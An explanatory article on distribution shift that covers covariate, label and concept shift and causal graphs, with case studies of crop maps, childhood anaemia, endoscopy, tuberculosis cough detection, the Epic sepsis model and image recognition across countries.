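# Why prediction models fail in other countries and datasets, and whether causal structure can fix it

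## What it means for a model to generalise to a new country or dataset

A prediction model is a rule, fitted to past examples, that uses measurements of a case (its features) to give a guess about something not yet known (its outcome). A hospital may use one to estimate which patients have a disease, and a farm ministry may use one to map which crops grow where. The examples come from a particular place, such as one hospital or country. A model generalises to a new place if its guesses are about as accurate there as they were in the original place. Accuracy usually falls, and some researchers have proposed building models on the causes of the outcome as a remedy.

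NASA and IBM first trained the Prithvi-EO-2.0 model on general patterns in a worldwide archive of satellite images, then fitted it to map crops using about 5,000 labelled samples from the United States. The fitted model assigns each patch of ground to one of 13 classes, such as corn, cotton, forest or open water. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) ran the released model, unchanged, on 37 scenes in 12 countries and compared its output with each region's reference crop maps. Average accuracy was 64.6% at the American sites, 55.2% in South America, 45.7% in Canada and 40.2% in Europe.

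Each of these regions is a domain, a source of data with its own distribution. In other studies the domains are hospitals or survey years. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the domains in the training data, and an out-of-distribution test uses examples from a domain that is not in the training data. The shift gap is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domain. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) computes both accuracies on examples not used in training. For the crop model in Europe, the gap is 40.2 − 64.6, or about −24 percentage points.

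That figure is rough. The American scenes were also new to the model, and Kolluru and colleagues count all 37 as out-of-distribution, so a strict in-distribution score would probably be higher and the gap wider. But part of the loss may have little to do with geography. The model uses three images taken across a season, and at a single site in Urbana, Illinois, its accuracy fell from 76% to 10% when the three images came from outside the growing season.

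The developers fitted the crop model by a version of ordinary training, with extra weight on some classes. Ordinary training, whose technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training examples and picks the rule f with the smallest average error:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and outcome of example i, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong guess. Some theorems bound the error of such a rule on future cases, but they assume that those cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) write in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that "all bets are off" where that assumption fails.

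### Three ways in which two countries can differ

Write X for the features and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and a distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out the two ways of splitting it into factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

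P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

On the first line, P(X) is how common each set of features is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome given the features. On the second, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(X|Y) is how common each set of features is given the outcome. Both lines are true of any data. They matter because each suggests a different pair of quantities that might change separately.

Covariate shift means that P(X) changes between domains while P(Y|X) stays the same. Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Concept shift means that P(Y|X) changes.

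An invented example shows what each does to a model. Suppose a clinic in country A predicts a disease from a single yes-or-no feature. Of every 1,000 people, 200 have the feature, and 60% of those have the disease. Of the other 800, 10% have the disease. Ordinary training yields the rule "predict disease if the feature is present", which is right for 840 people (120 with the feature and 720 without it). The clinic sends its rule to country B, and the table gives three versions of that country.

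| Per 1,000 people | Feature, disease | Feature, no disease | No feature, disease | No feature, no disease | Accuracy of A's rule | Accuracy of the best local rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 120 | 80 | 80 | 720 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Country B, covariate shift | 480 | 320 | 20 | 180 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Country B, label shift | 480 | 20 | 320 | 180 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Country B, concept shift | 60 | 140 | 200 | 600 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

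The shift gap is −0.18 in every version, but the right response differs. Under covariate shift, 800 people in country B have the feature instead of 200, and the rule is wrong for 40% of people who have it. The rule is still the best one available. Outcomes are harder to predict in country B, and retraining on this one feature would not help.

Under label shift, the disease is four times as common as in A, but 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy still have the feature. Most people without the feature are now sick too (320 of 500), so the clinic would do better to predict disease for everyone. Under concept shift, the feature is as common as in A but is now barely informative, since 30% of people with it are sick, compared with 25% of people without it. An association that helps prediction in the training domain but fails or reverses elsewhere is called a spurious correlation.

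The definitions overlap. In the label-shift version, P(Y|X) changes too, because the share of people with the feature who are sick rises from 60% to 96%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia epidemic, in which a cough becomes much stronger evidence of pneumonia although the disease produces coughs just as it did before. So a change in P(Y|X) does not by itself show that the illness has changed. A change in P(Y) does not establish label shift either, because the share of sick people also rises in the covariate-shift version, from 20% to 50%. Researchers also use the terms loosely. Gardner and colleagues apply "label shift" to any change in P(Y), and they expect almost every real shift to be an unknown mixture of all three kinds.

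Covariate shift can also cause avoidable errors when a model has many features. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) points out that a learning method with limited data tends to choose a simple rule that fits well where training examples are plentiful. If most of the new country's cases lie where examples were scarce, the rule may predict poorly there even though P(Y|X) is unchanged.

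### Causal graphs

The table records how country B differs from country A, but not why. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the cause matters in practice with a hypothetical sepsis model that works at one hospital and fails at another. Investigators see that the input data have a different distribution, so they apply the standard correction, reweighting the data, but it barely helps. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the solution was to calibrate the devices.

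A causal graph is a diagram of such reasons. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from A to B wherever forcing A to a different value, with everything else fixed, would alter the chances of B. Butler and colleagues use lung cancer as an example, and a simplified version looks like this:

smoking → lung cancer → weight loss

smoking ← age → lung cancer

In a model that predicts lung cancer, smoking is a causal parent because it directly causes the outcome. Weight loss is an anti-causal feature because the outcome causes it. Age influences both smoking and cancer, so it is a hidden confounder if the dataset omits it. A second illness in the medical records that also causes weight loss fits none of these categories. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) uses the term co-parents for such alternative explanations of a symptom.

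All of these variables may correlate with cancer, so correlation alone does not distinguish them. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen imagine two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait. One gene causes the trait, while the other only shares a cause with it. Switching off the first gene weakens the trait, but switching off the second does not affect it.

Each variable in the graph has a mechanism, a function that produces its value from the values of its parents plus some random noise. An intervention changes one variable's mechanism and leaves the others as they were. In the case that Butler and colleagues describe, a country widens its screening programme to more ages and to people who never smoked. Doctors then find some cancers earlier, in patients who are less ill and have lost less weight. The intervention acts on weight loss, so a model that relies on weight loss will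 now miss cancers. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) extends the idea to every move between domains, so that a new country is one where at least one mechanism differs. When the overall change is small, usually only a few mechanisms differ.

The graph makes it easier to guess which row of the table applies. If country B has more smokers and is otherwise like A, a model that predicts cancer from smoking faces covariate shift. If cancer is more common in B for some unrelated reason, a model that predicts cancer from weight loss faces label shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms.

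Schölkopf and colleagues note that predicting causes from their effects is very common in machine learning. In handwriting recognition, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and a computer predicts the digit from that image. Crop mapping works the same way, since the crop a farmer plants produces the colours that the satellite records. A corn field looks different in images from the wrong season. This changes P(X|Y), which label shift assumes stays the same.

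Hidden confounders can make both kinds of prediction less accurate in a new country. Suppose that smokers over 60 have a 20% risk of lung cancer and younger smokers a 2% risk, and that the dataset does not record age. If half of country A's smokers are over 60, the risk among its smokers is 11%. If only a tenth of country B's smokers are over 60, the risk there is 3.8%. P(Y|X) is about two thirds lower in country B, even though smoking has the same effect on each person in both countries. When the hidden variable influences both the features and the outcome, as age does here, a change in its distribution can change P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all at once (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025, *When Shift Happens*).

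The proposal being tested is that a model built on the causes of its outcome would lose less accuracy in a new domain than a model built on every predictive feature. It assumes that causes keep producing the outcome Y in the same way while other things change. The causes would then form an invariant feature set, which is a set S for which P(Y|S) is the same in every domain considered.

### Preparing for a new country and adjusting to it

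Domain generalisation is the attempt to prepare a model for a new domain without any data from it. The usual method is to train on several labelled domains and look for what they have in common. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, observe that this always requires an assumption, because something must carry over from the training domains to the unseen one and no data can confirm in advance what it is. Domain adaptation is the easier task of adjusting a model with some data from the new domain. Some authors, including Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022) in *Domain Generalization*, use the term only for adjustment with unlabelled data, meaning features without outcomes, but here it covers labelled data too. Adaptation is not always possible, and Butler and colleagues mention privacy law and the computing time and power needed for retraining as obstacles.

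How much unlabelled data can do depends on the kind of shift. Lipton and colleagues developed a correction for label shift that works on the table above. In country A the rule flags 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and under label shift those two rates carry over to B. The clinic in B runs the rule and finds that it flags half of all people. If q is the unknown share of sick people, then

0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.5

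and q is 0.8. The clinic now knows that the disease is four times as common as in A, and can switch to the better rule without having diagnosed anyone.

Under covariate shift, the rule would flag 80% of people and the same equation would give a disease rate of q = 1.4. This is impossible, so the clinic could tell that it had assumed the wrong kind of shift. Concept shift is harder to detect because the rule flags 20% of people, just as in A, and the equation gives a disease rate of 20%, even though accuracy has fallen by 18 points. The clinic could discover this fall only with labelled cases from country B.

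### Why a test at home does not show the loss

The standard way to test a model is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part set aside. In the example, this test in country A gives about 0.84 whichever version of country B the model is later used in, because the people set aside also come from country A. The test measures how well the model predicts for new people when everything about the country stays the same.

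Randomly splitting data pooled from several countries does not test whether a model generalises to a new country. In *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, Adjei (2026) predicted maize yields on 6,404 observations from five African countries and scored the models by R², the share of the variation in yields that a model accounts for. With random splits, which put fields from every country in both the training and test sets, R² was between 0.17 and 0.30. When Adjei held out one whole country at a time for testing, R² was below zero for every model, which is worse than guessing the average yield of the test fields.

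A home test also fails to separate models that will work elsewhere from those that won't. Suppose country A's records contained a second feature that always agreed with the first. A rule based on either would score 0.84 there, so the choice between them would be arbitrary, but perhaps only one would still track the disease in country B. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents cases in which training choices that made no difference to the score on held-out data from the same source had substantial effects in a new domain.

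The review *Risk prediction models for macrovascular complications in type 2 diabetes mellitus* considers any model without independent validation only a proof of concept for medical use. Some models do pass such a test. In *Forecasting stress transitions using ecological momentary assessment data and machine learning*, models that forecast stress from people's repeated reports in daily life transferred between countries without a substantial loss of performance.

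## Medical models tested outside the country or hospital that trained them

In medical research, external validation means testing a model on patients from another hospital, country or study. Researchers usually score a finished model on the new patients. As in the invented example of countries A and B, a low score may mean that the model transfers poorly or only that the outcome is harder to predict in the new place. Training a second model on the new patients helps to distinguish these explanations, and a study of childhood anaemia did this in 16 countries.

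### Childhood anaemia in 16 countries

*Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which are national household surveys with a standard questionnaire. The data cover 68,856 children aged 6 to 59 months, surveyed between 2008 and 2024. A child counts as anaemic if their haemoglobin level, adjusted for altitude, is below 11 grams per decilitre of blood. The features include the child's age, height, weight and recent illnesses, the mother's age and education, the household's wealth, and altitude.

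They compared four types of model. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it to a probability. XGBoost and LightGBM each combine many small decision trees. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on a large collection of artificial tables. It takes labelled examples along with the new cases and makes predictions without further training.

Brima and colleagues tested models on children from the same country as the training data, and then tested models trained on 15 countries on children from the one left out. They report AUCs of 0.59 to 0.76 for the same-country test and 0.58 to 0.69 for the left-out countries, although their country-by-country results have slightly wider ranges (0.53 to 0.76 and 0.50 to 0.70). An AUC of 0.65 means that the model gives an anaemic child a higher risk than a healthy child 65% of the time. The table averages their results over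 the 16 countries.

| Model | Average AUC, trained in the same country | Average AUC, trained in the other 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.664 | 0.633 |
| LightGBM | 0.665 | 0.621 |
| XGBoost | 0.673 | 0.626 |
| TabPFN | 0.685 | 0.630 |

TabPFN has the best average in the countries it was trained on, but its performance drops the most in countries left out of training. Logistic regression's performance drops the least, and it beats TabPFN in 11 of the 16 left-out countries. The averages in the last column differ by only about 0.01, so this is weak evidence for simple models, but it doesn't support the idea that more sophisticated models work better in new countries.

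Averaged over the four models, scores on the left-out country run from 0.58 in Liberia to 0.69 in Guatemala. Brima and colleagues conclude that the target country matters more than the type of model. On average it matters much more, but in some countries the type of model also made a large difference. In Bolivia, logistic regression scored 0.50 while the other three scored 0.64 to 0.66, and in Ghana it scored 0.67 while LightGBM scored 0.57.

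A model that scores low in a new country may do no worse than one trained there. Models trained on the other countries score almost the same in Liberia (0.58) and Jordan (0.59). Models trained on Liberian children also average 0.58 in Liberia, so training elsewhere did not lower the score. Models trained on Jordanian children average 0.67 in Jordan, 0.08 higher than the foreign models. Armenia has the largest loss, from 0.75 with local training to 0.64 with foreign training. The comparison is imperfect because the home models for Liberia learned from about 1,600 children and the foreign ones from almost 67,000, and the extra data may have offset some of the harm from training elsewhere.

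Anaemia in Liberia is hard to predict from any data. To explain this, Brima and colleagues point to malaria and inherited blood disorders, which cause part of the anaemia in Liberia and Sierra Leone but are not directly captured by the survey features. No type of model can recover information that the features lack. Unmeasured causes can also make a model less accurate in a new country, because a child with the same recorded features has a different risk where malaria is common.

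Brima and colleagues also trained models on each of 16 countries separately and tested them on the other 15, giving 240 transfers for each type of model. Most AUCs were between 0.55 and 0.72. The lowest were about 0.40, for logistic regression, according to the paper's results section, but nearer 0.50 according to its discussion. An AUC of 0.40 is worse than guessing, because the model tends to give healthy children the higher risk.

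A good result from country A to country B also did not imply a good one from B to A. Models trained in Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti or Bolivia did comparatively well elsewhere, while models trained in Armenia or Jordan did badly. Differences in altitude could produce this asymmetry. Altitude was an important feature in mountainous Bolivia and Guatemala but contributed little in the low-lying Gambia. A model trained in the Gambia has almost no examples of altitude's effect, so it would miss that effect in Bolivia. A model trained in Bolivia would learn the effect and lose little accuracy in the Gambia, where altitude varies little between children.

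Brima and colleagues give a more general version of this explanation, in which countries with many different causes of anaemia supply more useful training data. They did not measure that variety, though, and missing data could also explain the results. Every record from Armenia and Jordan lacked at least one feature, which suggests that those surveys did not collect it, and the researchers filled such gaps with a typical value from the training data. But missing data can't fully explain the results, because every Bolivian record also lacked at least one feature. The surveys' dates could also affect comparisons between countries, since the Bolivian survey dates from 2008 and the Malawian one from 2024.

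With fewer than about 200 labelled children, TabPFN beat the other three models, and with the smallest samples from Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and the Gambia it led logistic regression by 0.10 to 0.15. Its probabilities were also the most accurate on average, differing from the observed frequency of anaemia by about 4 percentage points, compared with 5 to 7 for the others. In both comparisons the training and test children came from the same country. The results therefore suggest that TabPFN needs fewer local examples, but they don't show whether it transfers well between countries.

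### Endoscopy images from Europe and Nepal

In *SAGE* (Oli, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), endoscopy models appear to have lost far more than the anaemia models, which lost about 0.04 on average. The paper introduces a dataset of 1,300 images of the digestive tract from 290 patients at Dhulikhel Hospital in Nepal. Oli and colleagues trained two standard image-recognition networks on European images and tested them on the Nepalese ones. The training collections included HyperKvasir, from Norway, and GastroVision, from Norway and Sweden. They scored the networks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive findings that are right with the share of true findings it detects.

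| Training images | Network | F1 on European test images | F1 on Nepalese images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperKvasir | ResNet-50 | 0.871 | 0.116 |
| HyperKvasir | DenseNet-121 | 0.838 | 0.169 |
| GastroVision | ResNet-50 | 0.574 | 0.127 |
| GastroVision | DenseNet-121 | 0.565 | 0.243 |

Scores fell by 0.67 and 0.75 for the networks trained on HyperKvasir, and by 0.32 and 0.45 for those trained on GastroVision. All four final scores were between 0.12 and 0.24, so the drops differ mainly because the starting scores differ.

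Oli and colleagues attribute the drop to a change of population, but several other things changed too. The European collections use different categories, so the researchers mapped these onto the Nepalese ones with specialists' advice and removed images whose categories had no equivalent. If a Norwegian category only roughly matches a Nepalese one, the mismatch produces errors when the network is tested on Nepalese images but not on Norwegian ones. The European networks also choose one category per image, whereas a Nepalese image can have several of 18 labels. Experts often disagreed about the Nepalese images as well. When three labelled the same 100, their agreement on anatomical landmarks was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

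The mix of images also differed. The hospital could not store full recordings, so the dataset contains only images the doctor chose to save, and specialists then favoured those with abnormal findings or clear landmarks. Some categories have few images, so a handful of mistakes in one of them can greatly change an average that weights every category equally.

Some of the difficulty would remain with local training, especially in the rare categories. Oli and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 on Nepalese images and scored it by mean average precision, which also runs from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.31 when larger categories counted for more, but only 0.18 when all categories counted equally. Mean average precision is not directly comparable with F1, so the difference between the scores would not show how much of the drop comes from training in Europe.

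European images were still useful. When the researchers trained the network on HyperKvasir first and then on Nepalese images, the equal-weight score rose from 0.18 to 0.40. So the network learned visual patterns from Norwegian images that also helped with Nepalese ones, and much of the failure may lie in the last step, where the network assigns labels to those patterns. Oli and colleagues did not measure how much of the drop came from labels, small categories, equipment or patients. The figure of 0.67 to 0.75 probably overstates the effect of the patients. Finding out by how much would require, for example, having the same experts label Norwegian and Nepalese images under one scheme.

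The same study tested how well five general-purpose AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, described the Nepalese images. They scored only 0.23 to 0.41 at identifying landmarks. But the researchers did not score them on European images in the same way, so the results do not show whether the models perform worse on Nepalese images than on European ones.

### Recording devices in tuberculosis screening

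Changing the recording device can reduce a model's performance even when the patients stay the same. In *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect tuberculosis from cough sounds, using three public datasets: CODA, from seven countries in Asia and Africa; TBscreen, from Nairobi; and a third from Zambia. Their best model had an AUC of 0.76 on new patients from the Zambian dataset and 0.58 on CODA. On TBscreen, it scored 0.74 for requested coughs and 0.63 for spontaneous ones, although the requested-cough group is small. Models trained on CODA or on TBscreen's spontaneous coughs scored below 0.6 on the other datasets.

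CODA shows how a model can go wrong during training. In the part that Zhang and colleagues used, each country had a different model of phone and a different tuberculosis rate (48% of participants in Madagascar, 40% in Vietnam and 16% in Tanzania). A network can therefore score fairly well by recognising the phone. The researchers closely replicated the winning entry from an earlier competition on CODA and compared its average prediction for each country with that country's tuberculosis rate. Among people without the disease, the predicted risk was higher in countries with higher rates, rising by 1.2 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the country's rate. The exact slope means little with so few countries, but the pattern was the same among people with tuberculosis.

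Zhang and colleagues then balanced the training data so that country no longer predicted disease, removed high-frequency sound and used a different network. The slope fell to 0.33. They made these changes together, so the result does not show which one helped.

The Zambian data allowed a cleaner experiment because many participants had coughed in front of several devices at once. The devices were three phone models and one professional audio recorder. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from one device and tested it on different participants, recorded with the same device or a different one. AUC was generally lower when the device was different. The country, clinics and disease were the same, so a change of device alone can produce a shift gap.

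Training on several phones helped somewhat. Networks trained on a single phone scored 0.675, 0.655 and 0.725 on the audio recorder, while a network trained on all three scored 0.732, well above the single-phone average but barely above the best. The benefit remained when the number of training recordings was equal, so it came from the range of devices rather than extra data. In CODA, by contrast, the range of phones gave the network its shortcut, because disease rates differed between phones.

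Differences between populations also matter. Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression that used no sound recordings, only nine items such as age, smoking, HIV status, fever and weight loss. It was trained in Zambia, where its AUC was 0.75, and its AUC fell to 0.65 on TBscreen and 0.66 on CODA. Its scores still varied less between datasets than those of the cough models, so the researchers infer that differences in recording are probably the main reason cough models fail. This is plausible, but the device experiment is better evidence for it, because a questionnaire and a cough differ in many other ways.

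The weights in that regression complicate the case for causal features. Weight loss, which tuberculosis causes, raised the predicted risk in all three datasets. Smoking, which is more plausibly a cause, raised the predicted risk in the model trained in Zambia but lowered it in the other two. Smoking can lower the predicted risk without protecting anyone. If a study recruits people because they cough, for instance, the smokers in it may have less tuberculosis than the non-smokers because smoking caused some of their coughs. A model that used smoking because it is a cause would still have relied on an association that changed between datasets.

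Zhang and colleagues also discuss an independent test in Peru of models from the CODA competition. AUC fell from 0.69–0.74 to 0.48–0.62, even though the Peruvian team recorded the coughs under a closely matched protocol. That team mainly blamed population differences, while Zhang and colleagues think recording conditions also played a substantial part. The fall in AUC is compatible with either view.

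### Sepsis alerts and hospital routines

Hospital records can change in meaning even when no sensor is involved. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic medical records, released a model that continually updates a sepsis score for each hospital patient. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

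The two figures measure different things. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which a Michigan researcher called imprecise and not clinically meaningful in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotics as a feature. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so a model that uses the order can predict a later billing code without alerting doctors to anything they don't already suspect. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a doctor had intervened. Some of the apparent drop in performance between Epic's test and theirs therefore comes from a stricter test, and would probably have appeared in Epic's own hospitals too.

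In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in one American health system and scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. Two hospitals that define sepsis differently could therefore get AUCs this far apart even if their patients were identical.

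The Epic sepsis model's performance also varies with the mix of patients. Its first version performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a nine-hospital study described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across earlier validations.

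Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and let hospitals adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. AUC was 0.82 at the University of Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new version is also a different type of model, and no site ran it without local adjustment, so the improvement may have little to do with the adjustment.

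The model's performance still differed between hospitals after local adjustment. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis more easily in people who arrive with it than in those who develop it during a long stay. At Michigan, 39% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory. The patients without sepsis probably matter as well. At Emory and MetroHealth, they typically stayed for about five hours, and a model should more easily rank a septic patient above someone with a brief emergency visit than above another very sick patient.

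The model's usefulness depends on how quickly a hospital can draw and process blood, because the scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan because the patient met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, before any blood count. The published AUCs therefore leave out these patients, for whom the model had no usable score. A hospital with a slower laboratory would miss more of these cases even if its patients were the same.

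The same score also meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of the remaining cases, Michigan would have to send an alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. Between 74% and 87% of the patients above these thresholds did not have sepsis. Because the thresholds differ, a hospital that copied another's could overwhelm its staff with false alarms or miss many cases, even if the model's AUC there is good.

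Live use also makes the model harder to evaluate. The study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so the model could help create the outcome it predicted. The effect is probably small here because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old version. It could be larger in a hospital that introduces alerts for the first time.

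### Whether a medical model should be expected to travel

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues that when a model performs worse at another hospital, the model itself is often not flawed. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he separates models based on biology from models that depend on how a hospital operates. A formula that predicts heart disease from physiological measurements should work everywhere. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital depends on admission rules, discharge planning and local habits, and Shah would be suspicious if one worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai. He recommends that hospitals share the procedure for building a model and each train it on their own patients, although vendors have an incentive to "learn the model once and sell it 10 times".

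The distinction is useful, but it does not sort the cases above very well. Anaemia is a biological outcome, yet models lost accuracy between countries, partly because its causes differ from place to place. A cough is biological too, but the model's data also depend on the phone. To judge whether a model should work elsewhere, one would have to know how each measurement was produced as well as what it is supposed to measure.

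Shah also helped write a proposal for a different kind of test. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) object that hospitals treat success on one or two outside datasets as proof that a model is safe everywhere. Researchers often choose those datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where the model will be used. Under the proposal, each hospital would test a model on its own past records, then run it silently, recording predictions without showing them to doctors. It would adjust the model with data from this silent period and repeat the test at intervals after launch.

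A local test is more relevant than an outside one to a hospital deciding whether to switch a model on. The four health systems with Epic's second version would have learned little from each other's results about which threshold to use. Outside tests are still needed to decide which models are worth trying in the first place. A test across 16 countries gives at least a range of likely results for a seventeenth.

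That range depends on which tests were published, and published medical tests are not a random sample. The failure of a famous model makes news, which biases the published cases towards large losses. Shah describes an opposite pressure, in which journal reviewers insist on models that generalise and researchers may abandon those that don't. Nobody knows which bias is stronger, so averaging the published losses would not give the loss to expect from a typical medical model.

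Local validation also needs local data, and the places that most need outside models often have the least of it. Brima and colleagues make this point about countries with sparse health surveys. Dhulikhel Hospital could not store full endoscopy recordings, and its dataset lacks age and gender for 44% of patients. The hospital could test a model on the images it has, but it would struggle to find out which groups of patients the model works poorly for.

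## Photographs, satellite images and language from other countries

Image-recognition models learn from large collections of web photographs, and the standard collections of the 2010s held few photographs from most of the world. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web data to trace photographs in two of these collections, ImageNet and Open Images, to their countries of origin. Of the photographs they could locate, about 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images came from the United States. In each collection, about 1% came from China and 2% from India, then the two most populous countries.

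The same team asked volunteers in Hyderabad, India, to find web images of bridegrooms and other subjects from their own communities. A model trained on ImageNet often classified the bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour. The test may understate the problem because the volunteers used web search, which relies on image classifiers and may have hidden the images that classifiers handle worst.

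*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial recognition services and one research model on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries, with each family's monthly income. A system was counted as correct if human judges accepted any of its first five guesses. Average accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems suggested food for a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home.

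Errors like these can have two causes. One is missing coverage, where the training data had too few examples of how an object looks in the new place. In that case the right answer for a given image is the same everywhere, so more varied photographs should help. The other is concept shift, where the right answer for the same appearance changes from place to place. Pooling photographs from more countries then gives the model conflicting examples, which it can label correctly only if something else in the image indicates the place.

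DeVries and colleagues mostly describe gaps in coverage, such as unfamiliar soap or a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. They trace some of these gaps to collecting photographs by searching for English words. A search for the same noun in Hindi returns visibly different pictures. But they also noticed that Dollar Street labels some photographs by use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot for keeping things cool.

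### Training on 100 billion images

Current models learn from far larger collections. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models of three sizes to match images with their accompanying web text, using collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. Such a model can classify a photograph by choosing the best match from a list of class names. Every model saw 100 billion examples in total, so those trained on the smallest collection saw each pair about 100 times. The table shows their accuracy on Dollar Street for the poorest homes (under $200 a month) and the richest (over $1,998).

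| Model size | Image-text pairs | Poorest homes | Richest homes | Gap in points | Poorest as a share of richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 billion | 29.4% | 62.0% | 33 | 47% |
| Small | 100 billion | 32.0% | 61.0% | 29 | 52% |
| Medium | 1 billion | 33.7% | 63.4% | 30 | 53% |
| Medium | 100 billion | 33.7% | 64.1% | 30 | 53% |
| Large | 1 billion | 32.3% | 64.5% | 32 | 50% |
| Large | 100 billion | 34.1% | 66.1% | 32 | 52% |

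On Dollar Street, the extra data reduced the disparity only for the small model, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it does so in general. The large model's average accuracy rose from 50.0% to 52.7%, but the gap between the richest and poorest homes stayed at 32 points, and accuracy for the poorest was still about half that for the richest. Larger models don't help much either. With 100 billion pairs, the large model was 5 points more accurate than the small one for the richest homes and 2 points more accurate for the poorest.

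The results look better on GeoDE, a set of about 62,000 photographs of 40 common kinds of object from six world regions. Increasing the training data from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs raised the large model's accuracy from 91.5% to 93.6% in Africa, its weakest region, and from 95.2% to 96.3% in Europe, its strongest. The gap in accuracy fell by about a quarter. But the error rate in Africa only went from 1.75 to 1.71 times the European rate, because errors fell by roughly the same proportion everywhere.

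Two newer papers also report accuracy gains that do little or nothing to narrow the gap between richer and poorer homes. *SigLIP 2* (2025) revises the type of model that Wang and colleagues trained. At matched sizes, the new model beats its predecessor by 3 to 4 points on Dollar Street, but its income gap is only slightly smaller. *STAMP* (2026) introduces a score that predicts how well a model will do on new data. On a 1,600-image version of Dollar Street, models with better scores were more accurate for every income group, but they gained more points in richer homes.

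The newer results cannot be compared with the 2019 figures to tell whether the gap has grown. The 2019 test allowed five guesses and used human judges, while the newer tests allow only one guess from a fixed list, which is much harder.

The scaling experiment is also weaker evidence about broader data than its size suggests, because the two smaller collections are random samples of the largest and so have the same mix of countries and languages. Seven less common languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, together make up 0.8% of the data. When Wang and colleagues raised each of the seven to 1%, results improved in those languages and on tests of cultural diversity, but got slightly worse in the common languages. Changing the mix may therefore help more than adding data in the same proportions.

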